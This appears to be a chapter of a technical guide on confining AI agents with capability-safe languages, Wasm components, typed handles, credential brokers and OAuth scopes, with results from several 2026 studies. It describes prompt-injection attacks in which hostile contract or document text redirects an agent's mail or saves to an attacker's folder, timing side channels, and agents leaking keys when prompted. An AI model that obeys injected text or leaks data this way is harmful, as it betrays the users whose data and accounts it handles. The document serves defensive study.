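Many agents now write short programs instead of sending one tool call at a time. The contracts agent's model can compare prices in the three supplier contracts by writing a loop that reads each file and returns only the results. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such programs use fewer tokens and make tool use easier to audit. A process sandbox sets the same limits for the whole program, but a programming language or its runtime can give each part different references, so the code that parses a supplier's text doesn't need access to the mail function.

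### What a capability-safe language must forbid

A language is capability-safe if a program can affect the outside world only through references that somebody gave it. The Spritely Institute's *The Heart of Spritely* gives the example of a solitaire game that receives two arguments, a window and a file for high scores. The game can draw in the window and write to the file, but it can't use the network or open other files. The programmer grants this access with an ordinary function call, without writing a separate policy.

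The language must prevent programs from forging references and from finding powerful objects under global names. In ordinary JavaScript, any line of code can contact a server by calling `fetch`, so a function that received only one contract could still upload it.

The language also has to restrict reflection, which lets a running program look up fields and methods by name. Suppose a mail object offers one method, "send to Dana", and keeps the user's whole mailbox in a private field. Java's reflection can often read private fields, so a program with this object could get the mailbox and send mail to anyone.

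In E, a programming language that Mark Miller and others designed around object capabilities, a new module cannot use files or the network until other code passes it that access. Joe-E, which Adrian Mettler, David Wagner and Tyler Close published in 2010, is a subset of Java. Its checker rejects programs that use features outside the subset, such as global variables that can change, and it hides library functions that would let any code open files.

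Hardened JavaScript does something similar for a language that was not designed for it. JavaScript already prevents forged references, but all code in a program shares built-in objects that any of it can change. A hostile function could replace the method that every array uses and then see other code's data. According to the project page of Endo, which develops tools for Hardened JavaScript, three additions fix this:

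- `lockdown` makes the shared built-in objects safe to share.
- `harden` makes a programmer's own objects unchangeable.
- `Compartment` runs code with its own set of global names.

For the contracts task, trusted code could harden a `sendToDana` function and three contract objects that each have only a `read` method. It would then run the model's program in a compartment that contains only these. A call to `fetch` would fail because `fetch` isn't defined there. However, a compartment doesn't limit running time, so an endless loop in the program could also freeze the trusted code.

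Agoric, a blockchain company, and MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, use Hardened JavaScript in production to contain other people's code. Most JavaScript libraries rely on global access, so a tool called LavaMoat identifies what each library appears to need and writes a policy. A person then reviews the policy, because a malicious library may also appear to need network access.

Endo's developers also planned an AI agent. In *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, kriskowal describes it as a background plugin with a few powers. It could exchange messages with the user, request more capabilities, and store capabilities under "pet names", which are names meaningful to the user. When the model wrote code, the plugin would show the user a request to run it. This brings back the approval prompt, and many users can't judge code. But if the code runs in a compartment with only a few references, a careless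 approval does less damage.

### WebAssembly components and WASI

Programmers can compile C, Rust, Go and many other languages into WebAssembly (Wasm). *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) explains that a Wasm module lists its imports, the outside functions it needs, and that the runtime rejects a module that refers to anything not on the list. Wasm also has no built-in way to load new code by name.

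Core Wasm functions exchange little more than numbers. The component model, which *Write Once, Instrument Anywhere* (2026) describes, wraps a module in interfaces with richer types, such as strings, lists and records. A component's "world" lists what it imports and exports. For the contracts task, a developer could write this one:

```
interface grant {
    resource contract {
        read: func() -> string;
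    }
    get-contracts: func() -> list<contract>;
    save-summary: func(text: string) -> result;
    send-to-dana: func(text: string) -> result;
}

world summariser {
    import grant;
    export run: func() -> result;
}
```

The host, the program that runs the component, supplies the imported functions. `contract` is a resource, meaning the component receives a typed handle and never the underlying file. As with Capsicum's file descriptors, the component can't forge a handle to a fourth contract. The runtime also checks each handle's type, so the component can't pass a contract to a function that expects another resource. The host still has to enforce the 15-minute limit and the single use of `send-to-dana`, because the interface doesn't express them.

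WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of such interfaces for files, networks, clocks and other system services. A WASI component starts with no ambient authority and can do only what the host allows. The current series is 0.3, and the release notes date version 0.3.0 to June 11, 2026. The Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3* calls the release stable and promises patches every two months. The component model had not reached version 1.0 when the Alliance published *The Road to Component Model 1.0* a short time earlier.

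The main change in 0.3 lets components wait for slow operations together, for example when one component streams a file to another. Passing a stream to another component transfers ownership, so the sender can no longer use it.

WASI's standard file interface is much broader than the contracts interface above. The host opens some folders in advance, and the function `get-directories` returns all of them to any code in the component. Debian's *preopens.wit* contains the definition from version 0.2, and *Module preopens*, from the widely used Wasm runtime Wasmtime, shows that the interface remains in 0.3. Wasmtime lets the host make each folder read-only or writable, but according to its source code, read permission covers every file reachable under the folder. If the contracts folder holds five documents, the agent's program can read all five. A developer can copy the three contracts into an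 empty folder and open only that one, or write a narrower interface.

Control over network access became coarser in version 0.3, which removed the separate network handle that 0.2 had. A component now gets network access through its world, so code that parses a contract can use the network as freely as any other code in the same component. The host can still refuse particular addresses. Splitting the program into two components would separate the parsing code from the code that needs the network.

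Wassette is an agent runtime built on this technology. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) describes how an agent can download Wasm components from a registry and use them as MCP tools. Wassette runs them on Wasmtime and gives them no access by default, which is important when the agent picks what to download. But the sample policy in Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* allows reading and writing everything in a workspace folder. Wassette also supports granting permissions while the agent works, which could bring back frequent prompts. The latest release listed in GitPedia's *Wassette* in June 2026 was from February, before WASI 0.3 came out.

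A program with few imports can still have broad authority. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) runs model-written programs in Wasm and gives them a single function, CALL, for every outside action. This lets the service check each action and avoid repeating a completed write if it has to run the program again. But if CALL accepts the name of any tool, that one import gives the program the authority of every tool behind it, and only the service's checks limit what the program can do.

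### How TACIT tracks capabilities in types

All these methods control which objects a program can use, but not what it does with the information it gets from them. The contracts agent's program has permission to read a contract and to return results to the model, which may run on another company's servers. If the program returns the contract's full text, it leaks a confidential document even though both steps were permitted.

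Odersky and colleagues built TACIT to prevent this. It is an MCP server that accepts programs written in Scala 3. The Scala compiler checks each program before it runs, and the program can access files, commands and the network only through a library of about 1,000 lines. The researchers treat the agent's model as a possible attacker. They trust the compiler, the library, the runtime and, optionally, a second language model that runs locally.

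The compiler uses capture checking, an experimental feature that adds a "capture set" to a type. The set lists the capabilities that a value of that type might use. If `f` is a file, a function that writes text to it has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, which means that it takes a string, may use `f`, and returns nothing useful. A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set, so it is "pure" and can't write files, contact servers or have any other side effect.

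A "safe mode" blocks ways to bypass these types, such as reflection and unchecked type conversions. It also restricts global objects to those with safe implementations. Unlike traditional capability languages, TACIT can allow some global capabilities, because a function's type must include any that it uses.

**Keeping a file capability inside its block.** A program gets file access by calling `requestFileSystem` with a folder and a block of code. The library creates a file-system capability, passes it to the block, and invalidates it when the block ends. If the block returned a function that reads Acme's contract later, that function's type would have to include the capability in its capture set. But the block's result type must be valid outside the block, where the capability has no name, so the types can't match and the compiler rejects the program. The same rule prevents the capability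 from leaving the block in a list or an outside variable.

However, the agent's program names the folder, not the compiler, and the library checks file paths only when the program runs. To keep the grant minimal, the deployer has to make the library refuse other folders or supply the three contracts directly.

**Classified text.** When a program reads a file from a protected folder, TACIT returns the text in a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can transform the text with the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and wraps the result again. It can also send the text to the trusted local model, whose answer comes back wrapped too. The compiler accepts this program:

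```
requestFileSystem("/work/contracts") {
  val contract = readClassified("/work/contracts/acme.txt")
  val summary  = chat("Summarise this contract.", contract)
  println(summary)
}
```

It rejects this one:

```
requestFileSystem("/work") {
  val contract = readClassified("/work/contracts/acme.txt")
  val notes    = access("/work/notes.txt")
  contract.map { text => notes.write(text) }
}
```

The function in the last line has the type `String ->{notes} Unit`, but `map` accepts only functions with an empty capture set. The program would have copied the contract into an ordinary file, which the agent could then read. None of the program runs, and the agent receives the compiler's error message so that it can try again.

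In the accepted program, `println` writes to two channels. The user's terminal shows the summary, while the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`. If the user asks how long the summary is, the agent can write a program to compute the length, which again only the user sees. Hostile text in the contract may still distort the summary, but that text never reaches the model that plans the agent's actions.

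The contracts task also requires sending the summary to Dana. An ordinary mail function takes plain text, so the deployer would have to add a trusted function that accepts classified text and sends it only to her. Odersky and colleagues leave such controlled releases to future work.

### What the TACIT tests found

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets. The secrets had the `Classified` wrapper in one mode and were plain text in the other. The researchers combined each of 12 user tasks with each of 10 injections and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets, sometimes while posing as an administrator. This made 131 trials for each model in each mode.

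| Model and mode | Leaks in 120 injection trials | Leaks in 11 malicious requests | Trials without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain text | 0 | 2 | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, classified | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.5, plain text | 3 | 8 | 91.6% |

Sonnet resisted all of the injections even without the types, so the injections can't show much about the types' effect on it. Most of the difference comes from the malicious requests, and there were only 11. The main reason to expect security against other attacks is the compiler's rule, and the trials mostly check that TACIT applies it correctly. The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the user tasks with it and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it.

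TACIT also blocked all but one of AgentDojo's attacks on two other models. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review recommending the attacker's hotel, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. Utility varied a lot. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the workspace cases, while CaMeL, a defence that tracks data while a program runs, completed 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4%.

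Writing Scala didn't noticeably hurt performance on ordinary work. On τ²-bench, a test of simulated customer service, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher on airline and retail tasks with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, a difference of five issues. Only 0.32% to 7.93% of programs on τ²-bench needed a retry, depending on the model and the kind of task, and those that did averaged 1.06 to 1.39 retries. Compiling usually took less than a second.

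These comparisons show that models can write the required code, but not that they can work with narrow grants. In the airline tasks, for example, `cancelReservation` accepts any reservation number as a string. A type-correct program could therefore cancel the wrong customer's flight.

### Where TACIT's guarantee ends

TACIT can't check what an outside command does once it starts. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. One of their examples of a safe command is `sbt`, Scala's build tool, but it runs code from the project's build files. An agent that can edit those files and call `sbt` can run anything its account permits, much as `npm run analyze` could in Wauters's game.

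Programs can also leak information through side channels. A pure function could take ten seconds if a contract's price is above a million and finish at once otherwise, and the agent could infer which is true from the delay. Each program reveals a little, but an agent can run many of them.

The types don't make the answer correct either. An agent can summarise the wrong contract without breaking any rule, and it can't check a summary that it isn't allowed to see. Errors are also hard to notice. In the AgentDojo version, TACIT hides the error message if a function fails while processing classified text, because the message might contain a secret. The program then seems to the agent to have worked, but the user sees nothing.

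The guarantee also depends on an experimental compiler feature. The core of capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that a further argument is needed to show that safe mode delivers all its promised properties.

### What LACUNA changes

TACIT checks complete programs that an agent submits. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later project by much of the same team, lets a developer leave a gap in a program for a model to fill as the program runs. The developer writes `agent[T](task)`, where `T` is the type of result the program needs. The model writes code for the gap, and the compiler checks it as if a person had written it there. The code can use only the names available at that point, so those names are its permissions. The code may also contain further gaps, which lets an agent divide up its work.

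The compiler accepts or rejects the code for a gap as a whole. Suppose the model writes code that emails Dana and then returns text where the program expects a number. In a language that detects this error only when the last line runs, the code would already have sent the email. LACUNA runs none of the code and asks the model to try again. The compiler's check doesn't help when correctly typed code fails partway through, for example when the agent saves a file and then can't send an email because the mail server is down.

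LACUNA also makes classified data easier to work with. In TACIT, the agent has to write the function for `map` without seeing the contract. In LACUNA, that function can contain a gap for a trusted local model, which reads the contract and writes code to suit it. The code still has to be pure, so the local model can't send the contract anywhere.

The added flexibility came with a lower success rate in the tests. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That is about 55 fewer tasks with LACUNA, though Zhao, Xu and colleagues call the results "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's programs for retail tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, it rejected 3.2% in retail and 89% in telecom.

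On AgentDojo, 7 of 949 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 against o4-mini-high. As with the mail capabilities for Dana and the lawyer, type checking doesn't stop an attacker from persuading the model to misuse a capability the task needs.

### Enforcing limits before or during a run

| | Hardened JavaScript | Wasm components | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it checks | As the code runs | Imports at loading, handles at each use | Types before the run; paths and hosts during it |
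| Code to trust | JavaScript engine, lockdown code, objects passed in | Wasm runtime, host functions | Scala compiler and runtime, library, any local model |
| Main cost | Adapting libraries that expect global access | Compiling to Wasm and writing interfaces | Writing typed Scala, with retries |
| Smallest unit it can cut off from all outputs | A compartment | A component | A single function |

Odersky and colleagues argue that sandboxes, including Wasm, can't stop a leak that consists only of permitted operations. This is true if one component can both read the secret and report to the agent. But a developer can put the step that handles the secret in a separate component whose only output is a result that the host withholds from the agent. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* likewise uses import lists to exclude side effects from whole modules. TACIT can exclude them from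 a single line of a program, without a new component for each step.

Checking at run time works with many languages, and the code that enforces it doesn't have to analyze the program. For most agents, a Wasm component with a narrow, task-specific interface is therefore easier to start with. TACIT is worth the extra effort when the agent has to process text that must be kept from its own model.

Neither approach limits a coding agent that keeps its ordinary shell, so the deployer has to remove the shell or confine it separately.

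### How to test the language boundary

The tester should write small programs by hand and run them the same way the agent's programs would run. As in the sandbox tests, each forbidden program needs a permitted counterpart that differs only in the forbidden step. LACUNA's developers used about 400 such cases, some that the compiler should accept and some that it should reject.

For Hardened JavaScript, the forbidden programs should try to call `fetch`, change a shared built-in object, and extract the mailbox from the object that sends to Dana. For Wasm, the tester can print a component's imports and compare them with the grant. If the component can use files, a test program should call `get-directories` and try to read every file under each folder it returns.

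Tests of TACIT should include three programs. The first tries to return an open file from its block, and the second tries to write classified text to an ordinary file. The compiler should reject both. The third requests a folder outside the grant. The compiler will accept this program, but the library should refuse the request.

The tester should then put a unique phrase in a classified contract and have the agent display the contract. The phrase should appear on the user's terminal but not in any data sent to the agent's model, including error messages and logs.

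## Keeping references unforgeable inside a language model's context

Under Capsicum, the kernel keeps the list of what each file descriptor refers to, so a program can't gain access by making up a number. A language model works only with text. It reads a handle in a tool result and writes it into a later call to use it. Anyone can copy, guess or invent text, and an attacker can put it in a document that the model will read. Trusted software outside the model therefore has to decide what each handle refers to and who may use it.

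The problem has become more common because MCP now depends on such handles. The protocol's July 2026 revision removed sessions, which servers had used to remember earlier calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something now returns a handle, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, gives the example of a shopping basket. The tool `create_basket` returns `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes that string when it adds an item or checks out. MCP treats the handle like any other string, so each server's developer has to decide what the handle permits. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, warns developers not to let a handle become "a magic token with unlimited power".

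### Three ways to write a capability as text

The contracts agent's handles c1, c2 and c3 can be indexes into a table that trusted software keeps for that agent, much like file descriptors. If c2 leaks, another agent that writes "c2" gets the second item in its own table, or nothing. This works only if the software can identify the calling agent without relying on what the agent says about itself. A hostile document can mention c2, but it can't add anything to the table. The model can still select the wrong contract by writing "c3" instead of "c2".

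**A random string can itself be the authority.** Amoeba, a distributed operating system from the 1980s, protected its capabilities with random numbers, so that programs could store and send the capabilities as ordinary data. E's network protocol has a similar "Swiss number" for references that people or programs store as text. A mistyped string almost certainly matches nothing, but the server accepts a valid one from anyone, so a leaked string works until it expires or someone revokes it. Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, clipboards and the prompts of other agents.

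A hostile document can't contain the user's string unless that string has leaked, but it can contain a valid string for something the attacker owns. For example, a supplier's contract might give the string for the supplier's own folder and tell the agent to save its summary there. The server would accept the summary because the string is genuine. An agent limited to the references in its own table could not use that folder.

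A signed token lists what its holder may do and carries a signature that only the issuer can produce. *AGENTCAP* issues tokens that name the agent, session, action, resource, declared purpose, expiry time and number of calls. Its gateway can check the signature without contacting the issuer, but needs current records to check whether someone has revoked the token and how many calls remain. A mistyped or invented token fails the signature check. A leaked token is useless to other agents if the gateway can identify who is presenting it, but otherwise it is as dangerous as a leaked random string.

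| | Table index | Random string | Signed token tied to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model leaks it | Useless outside this agent's list | Works for anyone | Useless to other agents |
| The model mistypes it | May select another item in the list | Almost certainly fails | Fails |
| A hostile document supplies it | Can only select from the list | Can point to the attacker's own objects | The attacker's own tokens fail |

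A deployer can combine these methods by putting only a label such as "c2" in the model's context and having trusted software replace it with a random string or signed token when the call goes to another machine. The secret then never enters the context. *AGENTCAP* works similarly, with a wrapper around the tools that obtains the token for each call the model proposes.

A model that has to copy a long string will probably succeed. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but sometimes stopped early or ran on too long when a string contained long runs of one letter. Models can therefore copy random handles easily, but may have trouble with handles padded with many zeros. Each test was a single prompt, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that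 needs a handle again after hours of work. Alexander thinks a harder problem arises when the software condenses a long conversation and drops the handle. With a table, trusted software can list the agent's handles again.

### How long a random string must be

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) bounds the chance of guessing a handle. Suppose N handles are live and each has k random bits. One guess matches a live handle with probability at most N/2^k, so at least one of q guesses succeeds with probability at most qN/2^k.

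For a million guesses and a thousand live handles, qN is a billion:

- With 32 bits, the bound is 10^9 / (4.3 × 10^9), or about 0.23.
- With 128 bits, it is 10^9 / (3.4 × 10^38), or about 3 in 10^30.

The exact probability at 32 bits is slightly lower, about 0.21, because the bound counts a case twice if two guesses succeed. The calculation assumes that the strings are random or that the server computes them with a secret key. A long string may still be easy to guess if it is built from a user number and a date. A failed guess must also reveal only that it failed.

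Alexander's `bsk_a1b2c3` has six characters after the prefix. Even if each were a random lowercase letter or digit, they would provide only about 31 bits, giving a bound of 0.46. Alexander doesn't rely on this string being secret. A server with user logins should check the handle and the caller together on every call. Without logins, the handle should have at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. A reference deployment described by the Agentic AI Foundation also uses 128 bits.

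Checking the caller stops strangers from using a leaked handle, but it can bring ambient authority back. Alexander compares handles to Google Docs IDs, which appear in web addresses but give no access by themselves, because an access list decides who may open the document. If the server only checks whether the user may use a basket, the agent can name any basket the user owns. The handle then only identifies the basket, and the authority comes from the user's account. To make the handle a capability, the server or a gateway has to check that this agent received it for this task. An index into a table of the agent's own capabilities does not need to be hard to guess, because a correct guess only finds something the agent already holds.

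### SecureClaw's invoice example

Ma and Schmid built SecureClaw on the assumption that an attacker may control everything the agent does. In their main example, an agent reads an invoice and emails it to an approver.

1. **Read.** A trusted gateway stores the invoice outside the agent's reach. It gives the model a reference ID, written here as INV_42, and a short summary such as "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". The gateway also records who may use the ID, in which session, until when, for which version of the invoice and for which destinations.
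2. **Plan.** The model works from the summary. It can put INV_42 in its notes and later calls, but it can't exchange the ID for the invoice.
3. **Preview.** The model proposes sending INV_42 to approver@corp.com. The gateway adds the caller and session from its own records and writes the whole request in a fixed format. It then uses a secret key to compute a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the request changes. A policy engine decides whether to approve the request with that digest.
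4. **Commit.** A separate executor, the only component that can send email, computes the digest again. It checks that the approval matches, is recent and has not already served for another request. Only then does it replace INV_42 with the invoice and send the message.

If a hijacked model changes the recipient after the approval, the digests no longer match and the executor refuses the request. An approval for one session doesn't work in another, and the model can't impersonate another caller because the gateway fills in that field. Ma and Schmid tried 25 attacks on this process, including forged approvals and repeated requests. The executor refused all 25 and accepted four valid requests.

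They also compared SecureClaw with three other defences, using GPT-4o mini. IPIGuard and DRIFT are designed to keep hostile text from changing the agent's plan, and Faramesh checks actions before they run. Besides AgentDojo, they used AgentLeak and Agent Security Bench (ASB). AgentLeak tests whether private data reaches the agent's answers, messages between agents or shared memory, and ASB has 2,000 test cases that include an attack.

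| Defence | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentLeak cases with a leak | ASB attack success | ASB utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 0.9% |
| IPIGuard | 15.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 99.6% | 22.1% |
| DRIFT | 2.4% | 59.8% | 72.2% | 87.8% | 0.5% |
| Faramesh | 22.9% | 60.8% | 94.0% | 0% | 3.7% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% | 3.2% | 0% | 88.9% |

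Faramesh stopped every ASB attack but leaked as often on AgentLeak as an agent with no defence, because its model still read the private data. A smaller test of 24 attacked AgentLeak cases supports this explanation. Removing the reference IDs let private data into messages between agents five times, while removing only the executor's check caused no such leaks.

SecureClaw completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 benign tasks, nine fewer than the undefended agent. Its high utility on ASB comes partly from the advice it gives after a refusal, such as to save a draft instead of sending a message. In a sample of 50 ASB cases, turning off this advice lowered utility from 86% to 70%.

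The ASB result for GPT-4o mini, an old model, also held for four others. With the defence in place, no attack succeeded against any of them, including GPT-5.6-Luna, which attackers manipulated in 64.6% of cases when it had no defence.

### What the summaries still disclose

SecureClaw's summaries deliberately release some private information to the model, because it needs some to do its task. The software that writes them keeps up to eight items from each list and 512 characters of each text field. It replaces email addresses, account numbers and web links with tokens such as EMAIL_REF_3.

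To measure which private details the summaries reveal, Ma and Schmid wrote 122 pairs of tool results, with each pair differing in one private detail. In 35 pairs (29%), the summaries differed too, so the model could distinguish the two versions. The revealed details were either plain-text names, malformed identifiers, or text in the subject line, the first 512 characters of a message or the first eight items of a list. The summaries hid all correctly formatted addresses and account numbers, and everything beyond the length limits. The 29% figure depends on which pairs the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary documents would leak private details.

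The limits also restrict what an agent can do. The contracts agent might see the names of the parties at the top of a contract but not the prices on page six. It could forward the contract to Dana, but it couldn't write a useful summary. The deployer would have to release more text or have a separate trusted model write the summary, as TACIT does. Hostile instructions at the start of a contract could still reach the model, although the gateway removes some suspicious markers.

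The gateway protects only the fields it recognises as private. When Ma and Schmid made it miss 1% of these fields at random, protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked cases, rising to 85 when it missed 20%. Hiding too many fields did little harm to utility in the same tests, so a deployer should hide a field when in doubt.

### Brokers that keep credentials away from the agent

An API key is a random string that gives authority to anyone who has it, and many agents keep their keys in files or environment variables. A hijacked agent can both use the key and reveal it. A credential broker holds the key in a separate process and adds it to requests after the agent has written them. One example is the proxy that replaces Claude Code's placeholder keys with real ones.

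*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that also limits what the agent can do with the key. The agent asks for a capability to use a named key for a particular kind of request, such as sending data to one path on api.example.com. If the policy allows this, the broker returns a handle. Each time the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the host, path and form of the request, rejects any authorisation header that the agent added, and inserts the real key. For SSH, a standard way to run commands on another machine, the broker accepts only approved types of command, checks the other machine's identity, and then runs the command itself.

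CapSeal's handles work only in the session that requested them. The broker identifies the connecting process through the operating system, so an agent can't impersonate another one. Every request also needs a new sequence number, a new random value and a recent timestamp, so an attacker can't resend a recorded request.

When prompted to reveal its key for a web service, the agent did so every time in both baseline systems and never with CapSeal. No system leaked an SSH key. The tests show that CapSeal hides keys but can't show that it prevents misuse, because no system carried out an unauthorised action, even in the baselines. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to an SSH command.

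In September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a similar product, Corvic Security Vault, which their employer makes (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026). The agent's code receives the name of a connector, and the vault adds that connector's credential only to requests sent to the connector's configured address.

All 16 of their probes gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code held no credential. Three outside servers that echo whatever they receive returned no credential, and a request to OpenAI's API failed because it carried no authentication. Another connector didn't work because the vault put the key in a header and the service expected it elsewhere in the request. The probes did not cover redirects, in which a server sends the request on to another address.

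Kenney and colleagues then rated eight threats by likelihood and impact, before and after adding the vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too much authority fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgments, not measurements, but the smaller drop makes sense because hiding a key that can delete files doesn't stop the agent from deleting files with it. In the GitHub attack from the first section, a vault would have kept the access token secret, but the agent would still have copied the private repositories. The broker therefore has to limit which operations the agent can perform, or hold a credential that already has narrow permissions.

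A programming language can keep such a handle from becoming text. *Turn* (Kizito, 2026) presents a language for agents in which the runtime gives the program a credential handle that the program can't print, save or convert to a string. The model therefore can't copy the handle, though the program can still use it.

### Using a genuine handle for the wrong purpose

A contracts agent that holds one reference for sending to Dana (m1) and another for sending to the lawyer (m2) can still send the summary with the wrong one if a supplier's contract contains an instruction to do so. Using a 128-bit string or a signature as the reference wouldn't prevent this, because nobody has forged anything.

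All four attacks that got past SecureClaw on AgentDojo were of this kind and used actions that the policy allowed. Three involved the wrong person or missing context, and one changed the wrong object. With GPT-4o, 5.1% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against *AGENTCAP*, some because the attacker chose an argument that the policy did not restrict.

Typed handles, which Wasm components also use, prevent some of these errors. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) uses them to hide private data from the company that runs the model. Before restoring a real value, it checks that the handle is in the session's table, has the right type and stays within the permitted folder. It rejected all 64 invalid handles in one test, and in another it blocked or cleaned 23 of 24 difficult inputs. But m1 and m2 have the same type, so a type check wouldn't stop the summary from going to the lawyer.

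Readable labels help the model choose correctly. SlotGuard might turn a file's path into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which still shows the folder and file type. With these labels, four models succeeded on 89.5% to 100% of 200 tasks, compared with 2.5% when generic placeholders replaced the private values. The tasks tested whether models could work with hidden values. They did not test resistance to hostile text.

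Labels also help the user notice a wrong choice. Any confirmation prompt should show "the outside lawyer" rather than "m2". The label has to come from the user or a trusted record such as the address book, because an attacker could name a file or account "Dana". For the same reason, the software should look up the handle and never treat the label as proof of identity. Labels can also reveal information. For example, the model's provider can learn from `[SENSITIVE_DOC_1]` that the document is sensitive.

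**Binding a handle to one purpose** does more to stop the wrong message. *AGENTCAP* ties each token to a declared purpose, but the model declares that purpose, so a hijacked model can declare any purpose the policy accepts. Trusted software can instead fix which object may go to which destination. In SecureClaw, the record for each reference ID includes its permitted destinations. If the summary's record lists only Dana, the executor will refuse to send the summary to the lawyer, even though the agent holds m2.

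The agent could still type a price from the contract into its question to the lawyer, because words the model writes itself have no reference ID. Preventing this would require tracking where the information came from, or giving m2 to a separate agent that never reads the contracts.

### How to test the handles

As in the earlier tests, a script should replace the model and make a valid call first. It should know every handle the agent has received, since a hijacked agent would know them too, and then try the following:

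| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A handle that nobody issued | Refusal that reveals nothing else |
| Another agent's handle, or a handle from an earlier session | No access to the other agent's or earlier session's objects |
| A contract handle in place of a mail handle | Refusal |
| An approved request with a different recipient | Refusal |
| The same one-time request again | Refusal |
| A request to a server that returns what it receives | No credential in the reply |

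If handles are table indexes, another agent's "c2" may also refer to something in this agent's own list. The tester therefore has to check which object the call reached, not just whether it succeeded.

To test a broker, testers should give it a dummy key and search for that key in everything the model receives, including error messages, and in the agent's files, environment variables and logs. Kenney and colleagues searched for common key formats, which can miss keys in unfamiliar formats. Searching for the dummy key itself avoids this problem, but testers should also look for encoded copies.

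## OAuth scopes compared with object capabilities

A gateway can hide a credential from the contracts agent, but it still needs one that the mail service will accept. For most online services, that is an access token issued through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `mail:send`. The broader the scopes, the more the gateway itself has to restrict the agent's access.

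### From consent screen to access token

Suppose the agent's application, which OAuth calls the client, wants to send mail from the user's account.

1. The client opens the user's browser at the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The link contains the client's ID, the scopes it wants and an address to return to.
2. The user logs in and sees a consent screen, such as "Contracts Agent wants to send email on your behalf".
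3. If the user agrees, the authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It may also get a refresh token, with which it can obtain new access tokens later without asking the user.
5. The client attaches the access token to each request, and the mail service checks that the token is valid and covers this kind of action.

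An attacker might copy the authorization code as it passes through the browser. The client therefore generates a secret and sends only its hash with the authorization request. It must reveal the secret to redeem the code, so an attacker who has only the code can't use it.

An OAuth consent screen asks the user for approval once, before the agent has read anything. That approval covers every message the agent sends until the permission ends.

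### How MCP uses OAuth

The Model Context Protocol's current authorization rules are in *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision. They are optional and apply to servers that the client reaches over HTTP. A local server using standard input and output gets its credentials from its environment instead.

An MCP client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses the request and tells the client where to find information about its authorisation server, and usually which scopes the client needs. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that MCP reverses OAuth's usual arrangement, in which thousands of apps use one authorisation server. An MCP client may deal with a dozen authorisation servers, some of which it discovered minutes earlier.

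An attacker who runs an authorisation server can try to make the client send it an authorisation code issued by an honest server. The secret from the login process doesn't help, because the client would send that to the attacker too. Clients must now record which authorisation server they expect and compare it with the name in the reply. However, authorisation servers don't yet have to include their name, and the check can't protect users of servers that omit it.

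**Audience binding** ties a token to one MCP server. The client must state that server's address when it asks for consent and again when it asks for the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to reject any token meant for another recipient. A malicious weather server therefore can't use the token it receives to access the mail server.

**Scope challenges** let a client ask for more permission while it is working. Suppose the contracts agent has `files:read` and tries to save its summary. The server rejects the request and names the missing scope, `files:write`. The client then requests both scopes, the user sees another consent screen, and the client tries again. The agent only needed to create one file, but the new scope may let it overwrite any file the user can.

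Clients combine the old and new scopes so that they don't lose permissions they still need. But nothing in the process removes `files:write` when the task ends, so an agent's authority can grow from one task to the next. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also recommends that servers ask for related scopes together, to spare users repeated consent screens. If a server's first refusal specifies no scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but the document describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

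MCP forbids token passthrough, which means accepting a client's token and forwarding it to another service. If the mail server needs access to Gmail, it must get a separate token from Google's authorisation server. Forwarding the client's token would let clients bypass the mail server's own checks, and requests could appear in Gmail's logs under the wrong program. With separate tokens, the mail server can also enforce limits that Gmail doesn't offer, such as allowing only Dana as a recipient.

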